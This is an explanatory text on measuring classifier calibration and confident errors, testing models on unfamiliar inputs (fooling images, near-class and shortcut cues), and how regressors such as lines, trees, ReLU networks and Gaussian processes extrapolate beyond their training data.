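Log loss, which requires no binning, is the average of −ln p over the test set, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct class. With two classes, a wrong prediction at 51% confidence has a loss of 0.71, compared with 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, is also a proper scoring rule.

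Log loss and the Brier score both mix calibration with the ability to tell the classes apart, so a well-calibrated model can have a high log loss on a hard task. Log loss becomes infinite if the model gives the correct class a probability of zero even once, whereas the Brier score has an upper limit. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox, log loss can't be calculated, because the model's output includes no probability for "fox".

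### Interval coverage

For regressors, the counterpart of calibration is interval coverage, the share of true values that lie inside their prediction intervals. Of 1,000 intervals at the 95% level, about 50 should miss the true value. Under a 5% threshold, a true value outside a 99% interval counts as a confident error.

Coverage ignores the width of the intervals. A regressor could reach 95% coverage without predicting anything by returning an infinitely wide interval for 19 inputs in 20 and a very narrow one for the other, so it makes sense to report the average width as well. Coverage also ignores the size of a miss. A house that sells for $1,000 above its interval counts the same as one that sells for $500,000 above it.

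### A good average that hides a failure

All these averages can look good while a model fails completely on a small group of inputs. Suppose a two-class model receives 10,000 inputs. On the 9,900 that are in-distribution, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. On the other 100, which are out-of-distribution (OOD), its confidence is 0.99 and its accuracy is 0. Assume the correct label for each of these 100 is the other class, so that log loss can be computed. They could be dogs of an unfamiliar colour that the model labels "cat", for example.

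| Measure | 9,900 familiar inputs | All 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94.05% |
| ECE, separate bins | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Log loss | 0.199 | 0.243 |
| Share wrong among outputs above 95% confidence | No such outputs | 100% |

The OOD inputs have a gap of 0.99 but make up only 1% of the total, so they add 0.0099 to the ECE. Most people would call a model with an ECE of 0.01 well calibrated. The maximum calibration error is 0.99 if the two groups fall into separate bins. But with the 15 equal bins that Guo and colleagues used, both groups fall into the top bin, so the maximum calibration error is also 0.0099.

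The confident-error rate reveals the failure here because the 5% threshold happens to separate the groups. At a 10% threshold, all 10,000 outputs count as confident and 595 of them are wrong, against the 496 that the model's probabilities imply, which looks like mild overconfidence everywhere. Interval coverage can hide a failure in the same way, as in the earlier example of intervals that miss for every patient with a rare condition. Reporting each measure separately for groups that might differ, such as cameras, regions or months, solves this problem, but only for groups that someone has thought of.

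### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a constant T before the softmax. With scores of 5 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 and 92.4% at T = 2. A T below 1 raises confidence. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

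Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and document classifiers. Before correction, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%. LeNet, a much older five-layer network, had an ECE of only 4.85% on the same data before correction. Temperature scaling also did better than a more flexible method that applies a whole matrix to the scores instead of a single constant. The matrix method raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49% because it has so many parameters that it overfits the held-out data.

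Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from the training objective, because a network that already labels nearly every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss got worse, which means the network's labels became more accurate but its probabilities became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they do not claim to have shown causes.

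They assume that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. No value of T would fix the 10,000-input example. At T = 2, the model's 0.99 becomes 0.91 and its 0.95 becomes 0.81, so the outputs that are always wrong still have the highest confidence.

Measures can also disagree on whether scaling has helped. In *endoExplain* (2026), a study of classifiers for colonoscopy images, the best T was 0.829. ECE fell from 0.0167 to 0.0115 and log loss from 0.0838 to 0.0829, but the Brier score rose from 0.0205 to 0.0206. Berta and colleagues recommend judging a correction by how much it improves a proper score, since a method can reduce calibration error while making the predictions less informative.

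### How well calibrated current classifiers are

The 2017 finding that newer networks are more overconfident no longer holds in general. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three established ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer ones were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

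Underconfidence on familiar photographs gave the newer models some protection against miscalibration on distorted ones. Blur, noise and similar damage usually lower accuracy more than confidence. In an underconfident model, this brings the two closer together at first, and the ECE of the newer models fell as the damage increased. Correcting the underconfidence removed this protection. At the highest level of damage, temperature scaling left the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models, 0.034 higher than it was with no correction. But when Hekler and colleagues distorted photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with the error rate in every model, including the newer ones.

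Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real shifts in the data, such as images from a different hospital scanner. Classifiers that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data than those trained from scratch. But methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data.

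Starting from a foundation model does not guarantee good calibration under shift. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, with a simple classifier on top of each. On clean pictures in two of the data sets, the ECE was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures and 0.024 for general-purpose ones. Under heavy simulated cloud, the figures were 0.44 and 0.25. At the highest cloud level, average accuracy was 0.15, yet the models were so confident that a rule to withhold low-confidence outputs withheld almost none. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers on foundation models for satellite and aerial imagery and found none that reported a calibration measure.

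A test set that overlaps with the training data can make a model look better calibrated, as well as more accurate, than it is. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compares two ways of dividing brain scans into training and test sets. When all of a patient's scans were kept in the same set, a ResNet50 classifier had an ECE of 0.0321. When a patient's scans could appear in both sets, the ECE was 0.0034, about a tenth as large. The three other classifiers in the study also looked better calibrated when patients could overlap. In practice, a classifier is used on new patients, so the larger figure is the relevant one.

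### Searching for unknown unknowns

The measures so far need correct labels, and people have to supply many of those by hand. To save effort, reviewers often check only the outputs with the lowest confidence, where errors are most frequent. This finds low-confidence errors, which researchers call known unknowns, but misses high-confidence errors, called unknown unknowns. In the 10,000-input example, a reviewer who started with the least confident output would read 9,900 outputs before reaching the first of the 100 that are always wrong.

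Random sampling can find such errors, but when they are rare it requires inspecting many examples. In their 2011 paper *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost considered a classifier that flags web pages with hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, someone has to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it classified as harmless.

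They instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. In an early version, workers waited minutes or hours for their results, so the team began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labeled offensive, which are easy to find. The team therefore split the task in two so that some workers had to find offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless. The final version paid one cent for five submissions and up to 50 cents for an error, with higher payments for errors made with more confidence. Other people trusted by the team checked the answers.

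For comparison, reviewers inspected a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence.

| Classifier | Errors in the sample | Errors among players' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors in the random sample were near misses. Attenberg and colleagues concede that reviewers could have found more errors by sampling only low-confidence pages, but all of those would have been known unknowns. They also trained a new model on the players' finds, and it learned to classify them fairly well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns.

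Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, used such patterns to automate part of the search. If all the dogs in the training data are black and all the cats are white or brown, a classifier may learn to rely on colour and confidently label a white dog "cat". Their method takes the outputs that are confident about one chosen class, such as "cat", and groups them by similar features and similar confidence. A bandit algorithm then chooses which group to sample for the next case a human will label. It receives a reward for each confident error found, minus a penalty for each label, so it returns to groups that have produced errors while still trying the others. Older results count for less because a group has fewer errors left as people find them.

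The team tested this on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, product reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. It created the blind spots itself, for example by leaving all dogs except black ones out of the training pictures, or by training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books. The human could label 20% of the confident outputs. Confident errors were more concentrated in the method's groups than in random groups of the same sizes, with entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, 32% to 37% lower. On the pictures, the full method collected more reward than random sampling, picking the inputs least like the training data, or picking the least confident outputs. The bandit soon drew less often from the white cats, which the classifier labelled correctly, and kept drawing from the groups with white chihuahuas and brown dogs.

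The experiment provides limited evidence about near-certain errors because its confidence threshold was only 0.65, so an error made with 70% confidence counted as an unknown unknown. The method also depends on errors clustering in ways the available features can describe. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that it would otherwise do no better than blind search. Later, Vandenhof and Law (2019) combined human and algorithmic search in *Contradict the Machine*, and *Data Excellence for AI* describes a 2021 challenge that invited people to find examples that models confidently misclassify.

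Neither kind of search measures how common confident errors are, because both are designed to find them. To estimate the rate, a reviewer needs a random sample of the confident outputs. If 300 randomly chosen outputs above the threshold contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, since at a 1% rate a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time.

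## Testing classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

A random sample of a classifier's past outputs reveals errors only on the kinds of input the classifier has already received. To find out how it will label pictures from a new camera, or records with a typing error, testers have to make or collect such inputs and run the model on them. An input can be unfamiliar because it lies far from all the training data, belongs to a new class that resembles a known one, or belongs to a known class but lacks a feature that usually accompanies that class. A classifier can do well on one of these types and badly on another, so each needs its own test.

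### Why a classifier always returns a label

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, and the software returns the class with the highest probability. A classifier of handwritten digits therefore returns a digit even for a photograph of a shoe. With K classes, the highest probability is at least 1/K, so the digit classifier's confidence is never below 10%, and it is that low only when all ten scores are equal.

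Equal scores are rare, and because softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest lead is enough for near-certainty. If one digit's score exceeds each of the other nine by 3, softmax gives that digit a probability of 69%. If the lead is 6.8, the probability is 99%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes much of the high confidence on unfamiliar inputs to this exponential growth.

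Developers could add a "none of these" class to a digit classifier, but that class needs training examples, and no set of examples covers everything that is not a digit.

### Scaling an input until the model is certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that many neural networks become almost certain of some class if one multiplies an input by a large enough number. The theorem covers networks that combine linear layers with ReLU, the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional, residual and pooling layers also qualify. The proof has four steps:

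1. Each ReLU unit is either active or at zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is an ordinary linear function of its input. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within a region the score of class k is vₖ·x + aₖ, with fixed weights vₖ and a fixed constant aₖ.
2. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight line away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a line that has left a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
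3. In that last region, the score of class k exceeds that of class l by α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ). For the class with the largest vₖ·x, this lead over every other class grows linearly with α.
4. The top probability is 1 / [1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes]. As the leads grow, every term in the sum tends to 0, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v in any region. If two classes did, the difference between their scores would stay constant as α grew, and they could keep sharing the probability. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, but they know of no way to enforce the requirement during training. The proof also requires a single class to have the largest vₖ·x, which holds for almost every input.

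No fixed temperature prevents the effect. Temperature scaling divides every lead by the same number T, so a lead that grows without limit still does after scaling. Withholding low-confidence outputs does not help either, because these outputs have high confidence.

The same argument applies along any straight line, including one where only a single feature changes. Suppose a clerk enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. If the classes have different coefficients for that feature in the last region, the top class's lead over each of the others grows with the size of the error, and a large enough error brings the classifier's confidence close to 100%.

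The six-point example shows this with a model that has only one region. Take a logistic model with slope 1 and midpoint 5:

p(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(x − 5))]

Here B's lead over A is x − 5. The probability of B is 0.73 at x = 6 and 0.98 at x = 9, the last training point. At x = 100 it is only about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴² below 1. With T = 10, the probability at x = 100 is still above 0.9999, while the probability at x = 9 drops to 0.60. Lowering the probability at x = 100 to 0.60 requires T to be about 234, which reduces the probability at x = 9 to 0.504.

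Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which score a class by how close the input is to stored points:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here xₗ is a training point, wₖₗ is the weight it has for class k, and γ controls how quickly its influence fades. Far from every training point, all the exponentials are close to zero, and so are all the scores. Softmax then gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. A second theorem states how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, and let W be the largest total difference in weights between any two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if

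r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln[W / ln(1 + Kε)]

If γ is 1 and each of the six points has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, then W = 6. The probability of B is 85% at x = 8 and 60% at x = 6. The theorem guarantees that it is between 49% and 51% at any x more than 2.4 units from the nearest training point. At x = 100, it is almost exactly 50%.

An even split is sometimes the worse output. In the river version, the logistic model is right at x = 100 and the RBF model is needlessly uncertain. In the fruit version, the logistic model makes a confident error. The RBF model's even split at least indicates uncertainty, but the model still has no "neither" output. Hein and colleagues regard a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

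### Confidence on noise and unrelated pictures

The ReLU theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are limited and scaling an image up far enough exceeds those limits. Hein and colleagues still used scaling to find valid images. They multiplied random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then moved every out-of-range pixel to the nearest permitted value. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After this adjustment, their four ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images.

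They also measured average confidence on less extreme pictures. The noise images in the table are scrambled training images and random pixels, which they smoothed and then restored to full contrast. For the last row, an algorithm changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible.

| Pictures | Trained on digits (MNIST) | Trained on house numbers (SVHN) | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
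|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own test set | 99.1% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 75.1% |
| Another data set | 82.1% (letters) | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 80.0% (house numbers) | 57.0% (house numbers) |
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% | 72.0% | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network assigned higher confidence to noise than to any of the four unfamiliar sets of real photographs, so confidence did not fall steadily as pictures became stranger.

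Results for one kind of noise don't carry over to another. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a digit classifier unsmoothed Gaussian noise, its average confidence was 91%, about twice the figure in the table. The networks also differed. Hein and colleagues trained theirs with weight decay, which they note reduces overconfidence by itself.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even when its level is misleading. They calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. For the digit classifier and Gaussian noise it was 90%, because confidence was usually higher on real digits than on noise. A reader who knows this gets some warning from a confidence of 91%, but would be badly misled by treating it as the chance of being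 right.

### Fooling images

The most extreme results come from searching for inputs that mislead a network. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm. It stores the best image found so far for each class, randomly alters one of them, and keeps the new version for any class in which it raises the network's confidence. They ran it on LeNet, a digit classifier, and AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

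For LeNet, the algorithm produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits, with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 rounds. AlexNet was harder to fool with images that looked like static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With images of regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

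Nguyen and colleagues then labelled the fooling images as a "none of these" class, retrained each network and ran the search again. LeNet was as easy to fool as before, even after 15 repetitions, but AlexNet's median confidence in the new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the results differed because patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained AlexNet also recognised 45 of 70 patterned images from another source as patterned, so it had learned something general about the style. The experiment did not test whether it would reject unfamiliar photographs.

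Averaging three networks with different designs did not solve the problem either. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, the search still found images that fooled the combined model with at least 90% confidence.

Their explanation is that a discriminative classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes. The part it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image can therefore lie in the starfish part, far from the boundary with any other class, and look nothing like a starfish.

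The algorithm selects images that the network classifies with high confidence, so these results show that fooling images exist and are easy to find, but not how often a camera will produce one. They matter most where someone has a reason to search for such images, as an intruder trying to pass a face-recognition check would. Both networks are now obsolete, but *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) finds that standard models still have a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly unfamiliar inputs.

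### Outputs that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network's predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This challenges the view that networks usually respond to unfamiliar inputs with arbitrary, confident outputs. The constant is close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier trained with log loss, that best prediction is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the classifier should therefore give each class a probability of roughly 10% when an input is very unfamiliar.

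They tested this on eight data sets of images and text. The unfamiliar inputs included distorted photographs, sketches of known objects and product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar each set of these inputs was, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The better this model could separate the two, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

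The product-review results are weaker evidence for the overall trend. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have lowered confidence by itself.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports that as inputs become less familiar, a classifier's output often drifts toward the class shares, the proportion of each class in the training data. The paper traces this drift to the weights. A trained layer responds strongly to the patterns common in its training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In the networks tested, these constants alone gave an output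 close to the class shares.

The drift did not occur for digits altered to mislead the network. These digits produced stronger signals than ordinary ones, perhaps because the alteration made them match the weights better. Kang and colleagues do not claim to know in general when the drift will occur.

Kang and colleagues' finding is compatible with the ReLU theorem because their theoretical analysis limits the size of the inputs, while the theorem covers inputs that grow without bound. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every score by 100. If an unfamiliar input gives one of two classes a lead of 0.1, that class has a probability of 52.5%. Multiplying the input by 100 raises the lead to 10 and the probability to 99.995%.

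In practice, the theorem matters most for inputs without a natural upper limit, such as payments, counts and some sensor readings. The drift can reasonably be expected, but is not guaranteed, for pictures and text made unfamiliar by ordinary changes such as blur or a new style. Neither protects against inputs designed to fool the model.

Predictions that drift towards the class shares in the training data do not always become more cautious. If 98% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the predictions drift towards "healthy" with 98% confidence. The network could then give a confident all-clear for a scan it cannot interpret at all, such as one from a broken detector.

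### A test for inputs far from the data

A suitable test set for an image classifier contains blank frames, several kinds of noise and photographs of unrelated subjects, with a few hundred of each. None of these images belongs to a class the model was trained to recognize, so every output above the confidence threshold is a confident error. The share of such outputs is a better measure than the average confidence, which can be low even when some outputs are confident errors.

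One way to test a classifier for tabular data is to take real rows and multiply one feature at a time by 10, 100 and 1,000. If confidence climbs towards 100% as the values become absurd, the classifier has the fault described by the ReLU theorem. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which values are absurd, because an extreme value of some features, such as the height of the river, justifies high confidence.

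Ready-made test sets need checking by eye. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examines four collections that researchers often use as unfamiliar inputs for classifiers trained on ImageNet. One of them, Places, contains an igloo photograph that is also in ImageNet's validation set. The paper also scored images by their similarity to a gallery of ImageNet pictures and chose a cut-off that accepted 95% of other ImageNet pictures. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly unfamiliar images also passed.

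If a test set of supposedly unfamiliar images contains familiar objects, a method is scored as correct for rejecting them, which can change which method looks best. *ClusterMine* (2025) estimates that about 60% of Places overlaps in meaning with ImageNet. Of the six methods it compares for recognising unfamiliar images, the one that scored highest on Places scored lowest on NINCOv2, a hand-picked set with almost no overlap.

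### New classes that resemble known ones

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "near" when they resemble the known classes and "far" when they do not. For a classifier trained on dogs and cats, a fox is near and a page of text is far. Near inputs share many features with a known class, so they can produce strong signals in the network, and the classifier's output may not drift towards a constant.

Hein and colleagues' digit network was more confident on unfamiliar inputs when they resembled digits. Its average confidence was 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on greyscale photographs. Training the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise lowered its confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, stayed at 76.4%. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that many newer methods do well on inputs far from the training data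 but still struggle when new classes resemble known ones.

Object detectors behave differently because they can leave an object without a box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on unknown objects at three levels of similarity to the training classes. The detectors were more likely to mistake an unknown object for a known one when it resembled a training class, as a zebra resembles a horse. They mostly ignored the least similar objects. Methods for flagging unknown objects identified about 14% of the most similar ones as unknown, and between 3% and 9% of the least similar ones. Similarity may not explain the whole difference, because the detectors tested on the least similar objects had been trained on street scenes and the others on everyday photographs.

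A test that scores only the boxes a detector returns leaves out the objects it fails to detect. In one older test set, a detector returned no box for 59% of the images, so those images had no effect on the published scores. If a car's detector misses a camel on the road, the error may be as dangerous as labelling the camel a horse.

The simplest way to build a near test set is to leave some classes out of training and test the model on them. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this as the set-up of open-set recognition, in which a model must label the known classes correctly and detect the rest. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on messages from 15 of 20 internet newsgroups and tested it on the other five. Its average confidence was 65% on messages from the new groups, compared with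 53% on the messages from known groups that it got wrong. The AUROC was 75%, so in a quarter of random pairs of one known-group and one new-group message, the new-group message got the higher confidence. In similar tests on Reuters news stories, confidence was lower on new subjects than on misclassified stories about known subjects, so the result from one dataset does not hold for all.

This procedure requires retraining, so it tests the training method rather than the finished model. To test the finished model, one can collect examples of the unknown class most similar to each known class, such as laptops for televisions or foxes for dogs. Montoya and colleagues first used labels to remove overlapping classes automatically, then inspected the remaining images by hand because many objects from known classes were unlabeled.

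The new pictures should resemble the old ones in everything except the class. If all the dogs come from professional photographs and all the foxes from night cameras, low confidence on foxes may reflect only the darkness. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) avoids a change of source by drawing its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. A large share of new-class pictures above the confidence threshold, or an AUROC not far above 50%, indicates a fault. Listing the labels the model gives these pictures also helps. If nearly all the confident errors on foxes are "dog", adding a fox class may be enough to fix them.

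### Known classes without their usual cue

A classifier can also fail on a class it has seen thousands of times. Training reinforces any feature that separates the examples, whether or not it belongs to the object. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it appears with a class in the training data but not everywhere. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues contained possible shortcuts. For example, one image that AlexNet labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, but no starfish shape recognisable to people.

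Suppose every starfish in the training data is in blue water and no other picture has a blue background. A logistic model might then learn to start the starfish score at −6, add 10 for a blue background, and add 2 for a star shape. This model would label every training picture correctly.

| Picture | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Starfish in blue water | 6 | Starfish, 99.8% |
| Starfish on white sand | −4 | No starfish, 98.2% |
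| Blue water, no starfish | 4 | Starfish, 98.2% |
| White sand, no starfish | −6 | No starfish, 99.8% |

The classifier correctly labels the two pictures that match the training pattern and mislabels the other two with almost as much confidence. A random test set from the same source would contain neither of the misleading combinations. The white dogs in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiment were labelled "cat" because they too departed from the training pattern.

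Regressors can use shortcuts too. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates closer to a constant, but adding speckled noise raised the estimates and moved them away from that constant. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

A change of style can remove many cues at once. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how many people the YOLOv8 detector finds in different kinds of pictures, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5.

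| Kind of picture | People found |
|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% |
| Sketches | 24.9% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% |

These errors are omissions rather than confident false labels, but the user gets no warning of them and can easily take an empty result to mean that nobody is there. The sets contain different scenes, so differences in the size or number of people may explain part of the gap. Drawn people also count as people in the labels, but a car's pedestrian detector would be correct to ignore a tattoo of a man.

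One can isolate a cue by building the four combinations in the starfish table from matched pictures. In some pairs, only the background changes. In others, the background stays the same but the object is removed, as happened naturally with the bicycles that had missing saddles. The model relies on the cue if its label flips when only the background changes, or if it remains confident after the object is gone. With 200 starfish, each photographed in water and on sand, one can count how many labels flip.

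People still have to guess which cues to test. Confident errors from ordinary use are a good place to start, as are features that nearly all training examples of a class share. Nguyen and colleagues instead erased parts of an image and recorded how far the confidence fell. Editing can create unfamiliar edges or textures, so the comparison needs a control, such as cutting out the starfish and pasting it onto a different patch of the same blue water. If confidence falls as much as it does on sand, the cause is probably the editing rather than the missing water.

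## Testing regressors outside the range of their data

A regressor, like a classifier, returns an output for any input. A house-price model trained only on houses of up to 300 square metres will still predict a price for a house of 900 square metres. That far from the training data, the prediction depends mostly on the type of model, because each type extrapolates differently.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

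Suppose the true relation is y = x², and someone fits a straight line to five noise-free points. Least squares gives y = 4x − 2.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True y | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Line, 4x − 2 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Error | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

Between 0 and 4, the line is never off by more than 2. At x = 10 it predicts 38, while the true value is 100.

The prediction interval should warn the user. The squared errors add up to 14, and a line has two coefficients, so s = √(14 / (5 − 2)) = 2.16. With so few points, t is 3.18 instead of the usual value near 2. The mean of x is 2, and the squared distances from it add up to 10. The 95% interval at x = 10 is therefore

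ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 38 ± 3.18 · 2.16 · √(1 + 1/5 + 64/10) = 38 ± 19

This gives a range of about 19 to 57, and the truth lies 43 above its upper end.

The interval did widen with distance, from 6 ± 7.5 at x = 2 to two and a half times that width at x = 10. But the formula allows only for noise and uncertainty about the line's position, not for a curve, so it treats the five errors as noise. Far from the data, the margin grows in proportion to the distance, while the gap between line and curve grows with the square of the distance. The true value falls outside the interval beyond about x = 5.6.

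More data make the problem worse by narrowing the interval around a wrong prediction. With a thousand points spread evenly between 0 and 4, the model predicts 37.3 at x = 10, with an interval from 34.9 to 39.7. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) explains that only a different family of models or different assumptions can reduce the gap between the truth and the best model in the family.

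The errors run from positive to negative and back, which random noise would seldom do in a large sample, so the pattern suggests that the model is wrong. An analyst who noticed this could add an x² term, fit the points exactly and predict 100 at x = 10. But the function x² + 0.001 · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) passes through the same five points and stays within 0.004 of x² between them, and at x = 10 it equals about 130. The data can't show which function is right. That takes knowledge of the subject, for example that y is the area of a square with side x.

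### Trees, networks and Gaussian processes

A regression tree splits the inputs into compartments at a series of thresholds and predicts the average outcome of the training points in the same compartment. All inputs beyond the last threshold share a compartment, so they get the same prediction. A random forest averages many such trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that its prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes and can't leave their range, so a forest trained on the five points cannot predict more than 16 at x = 10. Some forests avoid this constant prediction outside the data by fitting a line within each neighbourhood. In simulations in *Progression* (2024), the predictions of such a forest continued linearly, and the ordinary forest did worst of the four methods compared.

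Far outside their training data, neural networks with ReLU units make predictions that change almost linearly along any straight line from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* for a network trained on squared error. If a point at distance t from the origin moves a further distance h in the same direction, the change in the prediction approaches β · h as t grows, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes two layers, unlimited width and infinitesimally small training steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in experiments.

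The argument behind the ReLU theorem for classifiers shows only that a network eventually becomes linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks become linear almost as soon as the inputs leave the training range. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions outside that range had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

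The networks could extrapolate linear functions well, but only when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant during training or when some inputs had taken values of only one sign. For example, a plant that always ran at the same pressure provides no data on the effect of changing it, so a network's response to a new pressure depends largely on chance details of its training.

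A Gaussian process (GP) starts from a prior, which is a mean m and a variance v that apply before any data arrive, and a kernel, which states how strongly the outcomes at two inputs vary together. The most common kernel is

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the connection fades with distance. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of training points, k* those between the query and each training point, and σ² the noise variance. The prediction for the underlying function is

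mean = m + k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = v − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

Far from the data, every entry of k* is close to zero, so the mean returns to m and the variance to v. The same holds for other kernels that decay to zero with distance, but not for linear or periodic ones.

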